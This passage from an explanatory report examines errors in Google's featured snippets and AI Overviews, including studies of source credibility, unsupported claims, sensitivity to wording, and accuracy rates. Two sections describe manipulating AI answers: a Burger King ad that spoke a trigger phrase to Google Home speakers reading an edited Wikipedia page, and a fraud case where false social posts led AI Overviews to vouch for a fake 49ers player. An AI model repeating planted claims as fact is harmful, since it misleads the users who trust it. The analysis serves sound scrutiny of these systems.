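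The two teams probably also counted different things as ordinary results. Xu and colleagues collected every link on the first page. Aral and colleagues used a commercial data service and describe their traditional results as listings with a line or two of text each. This description suggests they left out many of the video and social media panels. If so, their comparison is similar to the one with only the first five or ten links, where the overviews had little or no advantage.

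Time and subject matter may explain the rest. Google could have changed how it chooses sources between 2024 and 2026, and a trending query about a basketball game leads to different sites from an old question on Quora. Neither study can separate these effects. The spring 2026 measurements are the better guide for US users searching for current topics that year, and in them the overviews' sources were about as good as the top few links. The less favourable finding may still hold for older kinds of questions or for other countries.

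A second result from Xu and colleagues does not depend on any rating. In an average overview, 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, and only 31.5% were among the first five links. In May 2024, Google wrote that AI Overviews show only information "backed up by top web results". Either "top" includes pages well beyond the first page for that query, or the description is no longer accurate. Google may be running related searches in the background, as it says it does in AI Mode.

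The sources that were not on the first page of results were no worse than those that were. They averaged 0.757, compared with 0.724, and only 3.4% were social media or forum pages, compared with 18.5%. Still, many of an overview's sources do not appear in the ordinary results, so a user cannot assess them by scrolling down.

All of these figures apply to whole sites. Facebook's single score covers both a hospital's official page and a prankster's, and a site-wide score would not have separated the glue joke from the sensible comments around it. A credible source also doesn't guarantee an accurate summary, since Xu and colleagues found source credibility and summary accuracy to be largely independent.

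### Pages planted to capture the answer

The errors described so far could all have been accidents, in which an automatic system picked text that nobody had written for it. But people can also publish material to change what a search engine answers. In its mild form this is ordinary marketing, and by 2017 website owners were adjusting their pages to win featured snippets, which they sometimes lost days later. More harmfully, people can plant false information.

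In his 2017 article for Search Engine Land, Sullivan wrote that most of the problem snippets he reviewed did not look like deliberate attempts to plant answers, and he blamed bad selections by Google's software. He pointed out that the errors favoured no one side, though many people suspected right-wing manipulation. Google had also told users, for example, that Republicans were the same as Nazis. He based his judgement on cases that had come to his attention rather than on a count, but he had been following the problem for about three years.

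A month later, in a case that was certainly deliberate, Burger King broadcast a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor said, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The phrase activated nearby Google Home speakers, which read out the opening of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. In the week before, someone who appeared to be Burger King's marketing chief had rewritten that opening to sound like an advertisement. Pranksters then rewrote it too. Engadget's *Burger King wreaks havoc on Google Assistant with Whopper ad* (2017) recorded a version in which the burger consisted of "100% rat and toenail clippings". Google stopped the speakers from responding to the advertisement the same day, and Wikipedia's volunteers restored the old text and locked the page.

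The stunt depended on the speaker repeating the wording of one page that anyone could edit. That also made the interference easy to find, because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every change, its editors noticed at once, and millions of people already knew roughly what was in a Whopper.

The deception alleged in a 2026 criminal case in Oregon was much harder for the people involved to see through. Federal prosecutors allege, but have not proven, that a man posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player or a wealthy property investor and persuaded women he had met on dating apps to put money into nonexistent investments. Prosecutors say he and an alleged accomplice received about $1.3 million, and that the FBI had identified 26 victims (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged*, 2026). The National Football League and the 49ers told investigators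 that neither had ever employed him (Hong, *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash*, 2026). A grand jury indicted him in October, and he was to remain in custody until a trial in December (NewsRadio 630 WLAP, *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case*, 2026).

Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. He had presented himself as a 49ers player on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. According to the court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), because of his false posts, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he was a genuine player. He then allegedly used the answer as evidence. The news site REVOLT relayed that the *Los Angeles Times* had reviewed an Instagram story in which he displayed an AI Overview describing him as a 49ers receiver and said, "That's not me, that's Google".

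The published accounts do not establish that he set out to deceive Google. He may have written the posts for the women and noticed only later that an AI Overview repeated them. Either way, three profiles on three platforms would look like three sources to someone checking his story. If three independent sources each had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be 0.8%, but if one man wrote all three, it would still be 20%.

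The team's list of players could have settled the matter, but only because the man's name was not on it. A system that looks for text matching the query finds his profiles but does not count the missing name as evidence, just as it did not count all the recipes that left out glue. Summarising made the problem worse. "He says that he plays for the 49ers" accurately describes an Instagram profile, but an overview that drops "He says that" presents the false claim as Google's own statement, which the man could then cite in support of his posts.

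Featured snippets were open to the same kind of abuse, but a planted page had to be the one page chosen for the box. In an AI Overview, it needs to be only one of several sources, and it may not have to reach the first page of results. For the trending queries that Xu and colleagues studied, sources from beyond the first page were slightly more credible than the rest, so there was no sign that poor pages were getting in this way. But trending queries concern events that many news organisations cover, while a search for a private person's name often finds little except what that person has written.

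## Turning source text into an answer

Even a credible page can yield a wrong answer, because its meaning can change when a system cuts out a passage or rewords it.

### What a copied passage leaves behind

In October 2021, a Google search about what to do after a seizure returned a featured snippet that listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth as things to do. The medical page it came from had correctly listed them as things not to do, but the snippet left out the words "do not" above the list.

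Restraining someone during a seizure can injure either person, and putting an object in their mouth can cause a bite injury or choking, according to *What to know about epilepsy and providing first aid during a seizure* (2023), a University of Kentucky article published by Medical Xpress. The article describes tongue-swallowing during a seizure as a common myth. Anyone who half believed that myth would have taken the snippet as confirmation.

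Lists are especially easy to separate from their context. On a web page, a heading and the list beneath it are separate blocks, so a system looking for a list of steps can copy the list without its heading. A sentence such as "Never put anything in their mouth" keeps its meaning when copied because it contains the negative word. But if the negative word is in a heading above four bullet points, leaving out the heading reverses the meaning of all four.

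Some extraction errors are obvious to readers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Featured Snippets Go Wrong, Consider Using data-nosnippet* described a snippet that included the word "Advertisement", copied from a Mayo Clinic page. Readers might have been puzzled, but they could see that something was wrong. The seizure list read normally, so readers couldn't tell from it that a heading was missing.

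A snippet can also omit the fact that its source is an opinion piece. Sullivan pointed out in his Search Engine Land article that the *Slate* piece behind Google's answer about Trump's paranoia was political opinion, not based on a medical diagnosis. Readers on *Slate*'s site have the headline and the rest of the argument to help them recognise it as opinion, but the snippet included only a passage. Google Home said "According to" and named the magazine, but listeners couldn't tell from that whether the writer was a columnist or a reporter. Sullivan thought the phrase was not enough of a disclaimer.

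### Google's check on the highlighted words

In 2022 Google introduced a check on "callouts", the words in larger type above some featured snippets. For the query "how long does it take for light from the sun to reach earth", the callout was "8 and ⅓ minutes". A language model called MUM compared the callout with other high-quality sources to see whether they agreed, even if the wording differed.

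This check works well for a fact that can stand alone. If one page had misprinted the time as 83 minutes, other good pages would give a different time. But Google described the check only for the callout, not for the passage below it, and a list of first-aid steps has no single figure to highlight.

Even if the callout had been one of the steps, the check might not have helped. Many good first-aid pages mention restraining the person or putting something in their mouth in order to warn against it. A system would find many matching words and detect the conflict only if it accounted for the "never" in front of them. Google has not said whether MUM could do that reliably.

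Comparing the snippet with its source page would have been more direct. The seizure error arose when text was copied from the page into the answer box, so finding it required no other website. Every word of the snippet was on the page, but the page did not recommend what the snippet appeared to recommend. A snippet can therefore copy its source exactly and still make a claim the source does not support.

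### Reversing a study's finding

The best-known reversal by a generative system predates AI Overviews. In November 2023, Memon and West gave Google's Search Generative Experience the mistyped query "problems with abort", and they reported the result in *Search engines post-ChatGPT* (2024). According to the answer, one study had linked abortion to four times the risk of infection and 2.4 times the risk of postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth).

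The cited article, from *The Texas Tribune*, was about women whose waters had broken too early. Those who waited had higher risks than those who ended the pregnancy. If, for example, 5 in 100 women who ended the pregnancy developed an infection and 20 in 100 of those who waited did, the women who ended the pregnancy would have had a quarter of the risk. Google reported four times the risk, which would be wrong by a factor of 16. Google's answer also left out that the women's waters had broken early, so it presented a finding about a medical complication as one about abortion in general.

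Memon and West found that Google had combined text copied from the article with new text generated from the query. Both figures were copied correctly, but the new text attached them to the wrong women. Checking only the numbers would not have caught the error.

A featured snippet could have made nearly the same mistake. The original sentence began "One study showed they were four times as likely", where "they" meant women mentioned in the previous sentence. If a snippet for a query about abortion had started there and stopped before the comparison, it would have given a similar impression. But a reader who searched the article for those words would have found the rest of the sentence. With the generated version, the reader has to notice that the figures now describe a different group.

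Aral and colleagues repeated this example in 2026 among their reasons for concern about AI search. It is good evidence that such an error can happen, but not of how often, because Memon and West were exploring divisive topics by hand on an experimental system that Google has since replaced. Columbia Journalism Review reported a more recent case, in which Google Discover, which recommends articles in Google's phone app, generated the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" for a *PCMag* article that reported the opposite. The headline promoted a single article, so a system can get a story backwards without drawing on several conflicting pages.

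Another of Memon and West's examples is less clearly a writing error. For "beneficial effects of nicotine", Google listed improved mood and concentration, citing an article about why smoking is addictive. Memon and West described this as manufactured information, but the article did attribute those effects to nicotine "at first", before explaining how regular doses lead to withdrawal. Google's answer left out that explanation. A featured snippet could have copied the sentence about benefits and misled people just as badly.

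### Merged people and invented theories

Google's answer boxes mixed people up before language models wrote them. Macaulay, in *A Google algorithm misidentified a software engineer as a serial killer*, reported a Knowledge Graph error in which Google paired the engineer's photograph with text from the Wikipedia article about a murderer of the same name. A knowledge panel could make this error because it combines material from different places, while a featured snippet copied from a single page could not.

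According to an early AI Overview, James Buchanan, who died in 1868, graduated from university three times after his death. The same answer placed John F. Kennedy, who was assassinated in 1963, at university some thirty years later. The most likely explanation is that the university had students with the same names. A reader of a knowledge panel may suspect that the photograph and the text don't belong together, because they are separate items, whereas a generated sentence combines facts about two people under one name. Some people have gone to court after AI answers confused them with somebody else.

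Checking an answer one fact at a time can miss errors that come from combining sources. For example, one page might be about John Smith, an engineer in Leeds, and another about a different John Smith, a convicted burglar in Boston. An overview might describe John Smith as an engineer with a conviction for burglary. Each fact would pass the check because one of the pages supports it, even though the man described does not exist.

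AI search services can also invent an answer outright. Memon and West asked two of them, Perplexity and Arc Search, about "Jevin's theory of social echoes". Jevin is West's first name, and the theory is fictitious. Both services described it confidently, with fake citations. A snippet system might have shown an irrelevant passage about echoes, but could not have composed an account of the theory.

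Ordinary search results have also included smaller pieces of invented text. Search Engine Roundtable's *When Google Search Snippet Description Go Wrong* (2025) showed an AI-written description under a normal link that called the page a "very long-winded version" of its subject, a phrase that was not on the page.

### Do AI Overviews hallucinate?

In May 2024, Google wrote that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" or make things up the way other language-model products might. It attributed most errors to misread queries, missed nuances in the language of web pages, or too little good information. It also said that overviews had misinterpreted a page's language in a small number of cases.

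The statement is hard to test because, as Memon and West note, researchers don't agree on how to define a hallucination. The abortion answer counts as one if the term covers any statement that its source doesn't support, but not if it covers only material with no basis in any source, because Google built the answer from a real article.

It is easier to measure whether the cited pages support an overview's claims. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews from their spring 2026 sample into 98,020 single-fact claims. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compared each claim with the text of the pages its overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

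| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less exact terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 1.4% |
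| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the plan was only to loop around it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0% of claims. Google's "generally" is fair for individual claims, since about eight in nine had support. It seems less fair for whole overviews, because only 41.9% of them had support for every claim. If each overview had 13 claims and errors were spread at random, about 22% of overviews would have been fully supported, so unsupported claims tend to cluster in certain overviews. In 64 overviews, no claim had support.

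A reader might disagree with some of the study's labels. The study counts a 10:30 finish for the 2026 Oscars as supported because the time matched a page about the 2025 ceremony and another page gave a typical length of three and a half hours. The estimate may be sensible, but it applies a detail from one event to another.

Two people independently checked both stages. In 100 overviews, they found only 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 that the software had extracted. The software had also missed 273 facts, so about a sixth of the facts in the overviews never reached the second stage. To check the labels, they examined 20 claims from each of the five groups. After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched the model's on 98 of the 100 claims.

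The model overrated the support for two claims, one it had rated clear and one it had rated vague. These two groups are so large that even a small error rate matters. If one in twenty of their claims were really unsupported, the total share of unsupported claims would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5%. But 20 claims per group is too few to establish such a rate, and a "clear" claim that should have been "vague" would not change the total. The checkers also worked from the references the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support the model had overlooked elsewhere.

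### Why unsupported does not mean false

Google's claim that AXS sells Coachella tickets may well be true, but readers could not confirm it from the pages Google cited, which named other sellers.

Only 48.2% of claims in the study's climate category had support, mainly because Google had taken temperatures and forecasts from live data. By the time the researchers collected the cited pages, sometimes days later, the figures had changed. School closures caused the same problem in the jobs and education category, where removing them raised the support rate from 76.9% to 87.7%.

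The researchers also left out social media and video pages, which are hard to collect automatically. Of the 9,449 claims they labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. They calculated that if those pages supported all of these claims, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

That lower figure probably understates the share of Google's claims that lacked support. Under the study's rules, a claim is ambiguous when one cited page contradicts it and a video supports it, and ambiguous claims count as unsupported. Giving only omitted claims the benefit of the doubt lowers the unsupported share to about 6.7%, or roughly one claim in fifteen.

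A claim can also be false when a cited page supports it. A cited page supported the advice about eating rocks, and the study's method would have labelled that advice "clear". The incorrect claims are the best evidence of errors introduced during writing, because a page cited in the same overview contradicts them, although some of these will also be forecasts that had changed.

Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and claim support are largely independent. This makes sense because a system can pick an excellent page and then misread it, as Google did with *The Texas Tribune*. And when a claim appears in none of the cited pages, making those pages more credible would not supply the missing evidence.

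But the paper gives no figure for the relationship between source credibility and claim support, and its results by topic suggest the two are related. The five topics with the best-supported claims, led by health at 94.8%, are all among the six with the most credible sources. Shopping and technology do poorly on both measures. Google may be more careful about both choosing sources and writing when the subject is sensitive, which would produce this pattern even if better sources did nothing to improve the writing. Even in science overviews, which cited the most credible sites, 8.2% of claims lacked support.

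### An early measurement, and the cost of copying

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) measured how often citations supported AI-written search answers, a year before AI Overviews launched. People assessed answers to 1,450 queries from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

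One example was an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, which credited it with "the first direct image of an exoplanet", a planet outside the solar system. The cited NASA page reported that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. The answer changed Webb's first confirmation of an exoplanet into the first image of one by any telescope. Such an error is easy to overlook because every important word has some connection with the source.

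The 2023 figure of 51.5% and the 2026 figure of 89.0% measure different things. Liu and colleagues required support for every claim in a sentence. If a sentence has three claims and each has an 80% chance of support, the chance that all three are supported is only about 51%. They also considered only the citations attached to that sentence, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited. AI Overviews in 2026 were probably better supported than the services of 2023, but by less than the difference between the two figures. The 2026 results also don't apply to every AI service. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of language models with web access in which even a top system left about 30% of its claims unsupported.

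Liu and colleagues also found that answers people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. They attribute this to some systems copying or closely paraphrasing their sources, which kept the statements supported even when they had little to do with the question. This is based on only four systems, but featured snippets had the same weakness. The sundial snippet matched its source but didn't explain how the Romans told the time at night. A system has to reword its sources to answer a question that no page addresses directly, and rewording can change the meaning.

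### Errors that copying could not have shown

Google had seen most of these failures in some form before it launched AI Overviews. The seizure snippet reversed the meaning of its source, and the engineer's knowledge panel merged two people. Google could have tested AI Overviews for both errors without waiting for users to find them.

Every word of a featured snippet comes from its page, so snippets could not have shown how often a language model would add claims that none of its sources contain. These omitted claims were the largest group of unsupported claims in 2026. A snippet also cannot attach a figure from an article to a subject from the user's query, as happened in the abortion answer.

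Long experience with snippets may have made this gap easier to miss. When a system copies text, testers can reasonably focus on whether the page is reliable and whether the passage fits the question. With generated text, they also need to check whether the answer follows from the page. Xu and colleagues told their checking model not to accept a claim just because the same numbers appeared in the source, and to make sure that each number belonged to the right person or thing. Similarly comparing the snippet's meaning with that of its own page could have caught the seizure error in 2021.

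## Answers that change with the wording or on repetition

In its 2018 post, Google described how searches for "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" brought up featured snippets that contradicted each other. Google accepted that both users wanted to know how reptiles rate as pets and should have seen the same answer. Each snippet could have been a fair copy of a sensible page, so comparing it with that page would not have revealed the problem. Only someone who tried both searches would have noticed it.

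Both are leading questions, worded to favour one answer. Unlike the query about Snoopy and Lincoln, they assume nothing false, and decent pages support each side.

### How a question selects its own answer

Google said this happened because its systems sometimes favoured "content that's strongly aligned with what was asked". A page arguing that reptiles make good pets looks like the best match when someone asks whether they are good pets, as does a page arguing the opposite when someone asks whether they are bad ones.

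Giving more weight to authority, Google's remedy for the Obama snippet, would not solve this. Suppose three equally authoritative pages are candidates for "are reptiles good pets", with match scores of 0.9 for the page in favour, 0.7 for a balanced page and 0.5 for the page against. Under the scoring formula used earlier for the Klan example, the page in favour ranks first at any weight on authority below 1, because authority adds the same amount to all three scores. The page against ranks first for the opposite question for the same reason. Even with a weight of 0.6 on authority, the balanced page would rank first only if its authority score were more than 0.13 above the others. Google said in 2018 that it was exploring other solutions, including showing several snippets together.

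The same preference for matching pages could produce answers supporting any political view. Google answered yes to both "Are republicans fascists" and "is Obama planning a coup". IBTimes UK traced the answer about Republicans to debate.org, a site where members of the public argue about political questions. Sullivan suggested in Search Engine Land that few people noticed errors on both sides because they usually tried only searches that supported one view. Someone who saw only one of the two answers could easily conclude that Google favoured a political party.

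### Early tests of generative search

A generative system could avoid the reptile problem by reading pages from both sides and summarising the disagreement. It could also make the problem worse, because the user's wording affects the answer twice, first when the system searches for pages and again when the model writes its reply.

Two early studies suggested that a query's wording strongly influenced the answer. In *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, Li and Sinnamon (2024) put 48 queries about climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week in June 2023. Software scored the tone of each query and answer from −1 to +1, giving "why alternative energy is bad" −0.75 and "renewable energy is important" 0.84. Query and answer scores had a correlation of 0.46, so the tone of the query accounted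 for about a fifth of the variation in the tone of the answers. Li and Sinnamon also classified the answers from Bing Chat and Perplexity by hand. About 81% supported the view expressed in the query, and only 10% to 12% opposed it.

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, watched 21 people use Perplexity, Bing's chat service and You.com. Nineteen complained that answers to opinionated questions lacked other viewpoints. One said the answer seemed to conform to the question even though the cited sources discussed both "negatives and positives". The researchers then ran 168 debate questions through the same services, including "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Between 50% and 80% of the answers, depending on the service, did not include points both for and against. Perplexity's answers were the most one-sided and also the longest,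 so lack of space was not the reason.

Neither study asked the same question in opposite ways, as in Google's reptile example, so their figures are hard to interpret. One of Li and Sinnamon's queries was "vaccination benefits", and a good answer to that is bound to be positive. A one-sided answer may also be right when nearly all the evidence is on one side. The comment about the cited sources is better evidence of a fault, since it describes a system leaving out material it had found. However, the studies tested services from 2023 and 2024, and none of them was Google's.

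### Asking whether something is safe or unsafe

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a reptile test for AI Overviews. The researchers sent Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy and assessed the results, a method called an algorithm audit. People had typed 1,037 of these questions into Bing. The other 471 were 157 questions in three versions each, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" The researchers collected the results in April 2025, from a US address and without logging in.

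For 118 of the 157 questions, all three versions produced an AI Overview. People read these 354 overviews and judged whether each dealt mainly with benefits, mainly with harms or with both equally. There was no statistically significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the answer. Differences between topics could have created a false link in the earlier studies, but not in this one, because every topic appeared in all three versions.

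The result is reassuring, but it does not prove that wording has no effect. If there were no link, a pattern at least as strong as the one the study found would still appear by chance about 8% of the time, close to the usual cut-off of 5%. The strength of the link, calculated from the study's figures, is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also treated the 354 answers as unrelated, and comparing the three answers to each question directly might have detected smaller effects. The study does make it unlikely that answers on most topics reverse as they did in the reptile snippets.

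In the audit, the wording of a question affected whether a featured snippet appeared. Snippets accompanied 48% of the negative versions, which a worried parent might use to ask whether something was unsafe, and 25% of the neutral ones. Only eight questions produced a snippet in all three versions, so the audit cannot show whether snippets still had the old fault in 2025.

Across all 1,508 questions, AI Overviews appeared for 84% and featured snippets for 33%. Both appeared for 322 questions, and in about a third of those cases they were inconsistent with each other:

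| Type of inconsistency | Whole answers | Highlighted parts only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers, such as times or amounts | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatches, such as different conditions or levels of risk | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

Only about six pairs of whole answers directly contradicted each other. One pair was about eating feta cheese during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. Most of the inconsistencies involved numbers, and they affected 57% of the pairs that answered "when" questions. Many could reflect real differences between reputable sources, since babies reach stages at different ages. The audit did not establish which box was right, so the 32.3% is not an error rate. But a parent who read only the highlighted words, as people in a hurry may do, saw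 more inconsistencies than one who read everything.

Hu and colleagues found that only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets advised the user to consult a health professional. They acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need this advice, and some, such as how to fold a nappy, do not. AI Overviews fully addressed the question in 97% of cases, compared with 89% for snippets. Snippets relied more on business and shopping sites.

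The researchers also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had included in the code of the results pages but hidden from users. Some contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material, and 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Google evidently decides not to show some answers after the model has written them, which may help explain why the visible answers stayed consistent when the wording changed.

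### When the wording comes from a conspiracy theory

Kasianenko and colleagues found less reassuring results when they studied searches about chemtrails and 15-minute cities. They compared general searches on each topic, such as "15-minute cities", with searches a believer might use, such as "15 minute city segregation", which hints at the alleged plot. They drew their examples from open forums and Google Trends. The believers' wordings produced notably different overviews, especially when they referred to lesser-known parts of a theory.

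For chemtrails, the overviews very rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. Google had already demoted problematic results on the subject after researchers criticised it in 2015. Bruns (2025), in *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations*, reported on a conference talk about the team's earlier chemtrails work. The ordinary results were much the same whether a query supported the theory or challenged it. The overviews usually did not explicitly challenge the belief, which is a milder fault than promoting it.

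Some overviews about 15-minute cities did reinforce the belief. For example, the answer to "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" explained the two planning ideas correctly, then added that critics focused on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The user had supplied the word "control", and the overview treated it as a recognised part of the subject. Another overview linked to a book on Amazon by a prominent conspiracy theorist. The ordinary search results also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

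This is compatible with the result for pregnancy and baby care. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" reverses the slant of a question but not its subject, and a good medical page on juice for infants answers both versions. Adding "segregation" to "15-minute cities" introduces an idea found mainly on pages by people who believe in the plot, so the system retrieves different material. The two studies also measured different things. The audit's three categories of tone would not have shown whether an overview with a neutral tone accepted the user's framing.

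If this explanation is right, AI Overviews should resist leading questions best when reputable pages address their exact wording. Tests with false premises fit that pattern. Google's overviews mostly passed the NPR test, which used stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. They did worse on events that testers had made up, according to *Google Search* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews technology for families. AI Overviews rejected those and similar false premises only about half the time, and AI Mode about 80% of the time. Asked about a Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data privacy, an AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named the defendant. There was no such ruling, and no news organisation had any reason to publish a denial.

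Opinion questions remain the least tested. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions opened by agreeing or disagreeing, compared with 5.6% of replies from Google's Gemini model used on its own. The topics included whether militaries should use robots and whether immigration laws need reform. The study did not include the opposite questions, so it doesn't show whether AI Overviews would also have agreed with those.

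### Different answers to the same words

TechSpot reported that Google sometimes generates different AI Overviews for the same query seconds apart. The software running a language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones, and a different choice early in a paragraph can change what follows. The system may also retrieve different pages each time.

To measure the effect of repetition, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, so that no news could break in between. It compared the two lists of sources by dividing the number of pages they shared by the number of distinct pages across both lists. The average was 0.66 for AI Overviews, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing about eight pages, and 0.78 for ordinary results, equivalent to sharing nearly nine. Ordinary results also vary, but users can see that the links have changed.

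Trivial edits to the query widened the gap. The researchers changed "what is" to "what's", shortened "United States" to "U.S." or added a question mark. Compared with repeating the query unchanged, the similarity of sources fell by 29% for the overviews and 14% for ordinary results, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The text of an overview tended to change more when its sources changed more. Random variation like this makes the effect of a leading question harder to detect, which is another reason not to treat the safe-and-unsafe test as proof that wording has no effect.

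Changes in an answer's substance matter more than changes in its phrasing. Common Sense Media tested AI Overviews and AI Mode between May and July 2026, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. In its history tests, 43% of repeated, identical queries produced answers that differed materially, for example in accuracy, depth or perspective. When testers asked who created the first accurate world map, one AI Overview focused on European mapmakers, while another included a wider range of historical and modern figures.

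In the same assessment, 92% of the history answers were rated adequate or better, so many of the differences must have been between two acceptable answers, and the 43% is not an error rate. "Who created the first accurate world map" has no single correct answer, because it depends on how accurate a map has to be. The figure also depends on how many times the testers repeated each query, which the assessment does not specify. If each answer had a one-in-five chance of leaving out something important, two runs would differ in this respect 32% of the time, but four runs would include at least one difference 59% of the time.

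The variation was more serious when a child appeared to be in danger. The same message could bring up a crisis line, a list of links or nothing. When a message clearly called for a helpline or a medical referral, AI Overviews provided one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. Common Sense Media gave both features its lowest rating, "unacceptable risk". It gets some funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial control. Google reviewed a draft for factual errors and indicated it had made changes in response to some of the prompts.

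Shopping advice also varies. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) repeated product queries and found that, on average, 42% of the products recommended in either of two AI Overviews appeared in both. For ChatGPT the figure was 18%, and its answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's. This variation probably matters little to shoppers, but a company cannot tell from one search whether Google recommends its product.

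Searching the web does not reliably make a model more consistent. For *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), researchers gave AI models the same test questions repeatedly. On a test of social bias, the models changed their answers on 14.7% of questions in the chat interface without web search and on 21.2% with it. On a safety test, search reduced inconsistency from 12.3% to 8.4% in the chat interface but doubled it when the researchers queried the models directly through software. Search can make an answer more consistent if it keeps finding the same good page, or less consistent if it finds a different mix of pages each time.

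Google is more consistent about when it shows an overview than about what the overview contains. Xu and colleagues found that when a query came up again on a later day in the spring 2026 sample, the presence or absence of an overview matched the previous occasion 95.9% of the time. Because most of their queries had no overview, agreement would have been roughly 76% even if Google had shown overviews at random at the same overall rate. The difference suggests that Google is fairly consistent in choosing which queries to answer.

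The reptile snippets gave Google good reason to test AI Overviews with pairs of opposite questions. They gave less warning that repeating a question could change the answer, because a featured snippet that a tester had checked would look the same to other users for as long as Google kept copying the same passage. Still, there were public signs of the problem before AI Overviews launched, since most of the answers that Li and Sinnamon collected in 2023 changed from day to day. When answers vary, a teacher who tries a question before a lesson cannot know what the pupils will see, and someone who complains about an answer may be unable to reproduce it. If a dangerous error appears in one run out of ten, a single check will miss it 90% of the time, and a tester would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

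## How often the answers are wrong

Published error rates for Google's answers range from less than one in 7 million to more than one in five. The rates differ mostly because their sources defined errors differently and covered different queries.

### The 97.4% figure for featured snippets

In its 2018 post, Google cited an outside test that found a "97.4 percent accuracy rate for featured snippets and related formats". Stone Temple, a digital marketing firm that later became part of Perficient, ran the test in early 2017, putting 5,000 questions about everyday facts to Google search and four voice assistants. According to Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2017* (2017), Google search answered 74.3% of the questions with something other than ordinary links, and 97.4% of those answers were complete and correct. About 97 of the roughly 3,715 answers were therefore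 incomplete or wrong.

The standard was fairly strict. Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2018* (2018), a follow-up that covered only the assistants, said that giving Abraham Lincoln's birth date to someone who asked his age would not count. Jokes and partial answers also failed, so some of the 97 were probably incomplete rather than false. At least one was plainly wrong, because Google answered a question about the cocona, a Peruvian fruit, as if it were about coconuts.

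The 97.4% figure covers featured snippets and knowledge panels together. If the panels were more reliable, as is likely for simple facts like heights and birth dates, the rate for snippets alone was lower.

The test also missed the errors that made snippets notorious, because Stone Temple deliberately avoided "oddball queries" that might trip the systems up. It published its first results in March 2017, the same month a Google snippet claimed that Obama was planning a coup. In its 2018 follow-up, Stone Temple concluded that basically all the errors were obvious and would not fundamentally mislead anyone. That may be true of the questions it asked, but the error was not obvious to the student who read out the snippet about presidents in the Klan.

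In April 2017, Google wrote that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning "offensive or clearly misleading content". This figure covers all search results, including ordinary links, and leaves out everyday mistakes such as a wrong date. Google was handling trillions of searches a year. At that rate, each trillion would include 2.5 billion such queries, or about 7 million a day.

### What Google has said about AI Overviews

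In May 2024 Google wrote that in its own tests the accuracy of AI Overviews was "on par with" that of featured snippets. It did not publish the two rates, the queries or its definition of accuracy. The claim could well be true of typical queries but might not hold for the unusual ones whose answers had just embarrassed the company. If overviews appeared on more searches than snippets did, equal accuracy would also mean more wrong answers in total.

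In the same post, Google reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed an overview. It defined a violation as content that was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. The figure is not an error rate, because an answer can get a fact wrong, such as a museum's opening date, without breaking those rules. It also gives a query typed once the same weight as one typed a million times, and it includes only the violations Google had found.

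### Oumi's test for the *New York Times*

Oumi, an AI start-up, ran the best-known outside test of AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*. The newspaper's report, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes two rounds of 4,326 Google searches. In October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, 85% of the answers were correct. In February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3, 91% were correct. But the share of correct answers that the cited pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

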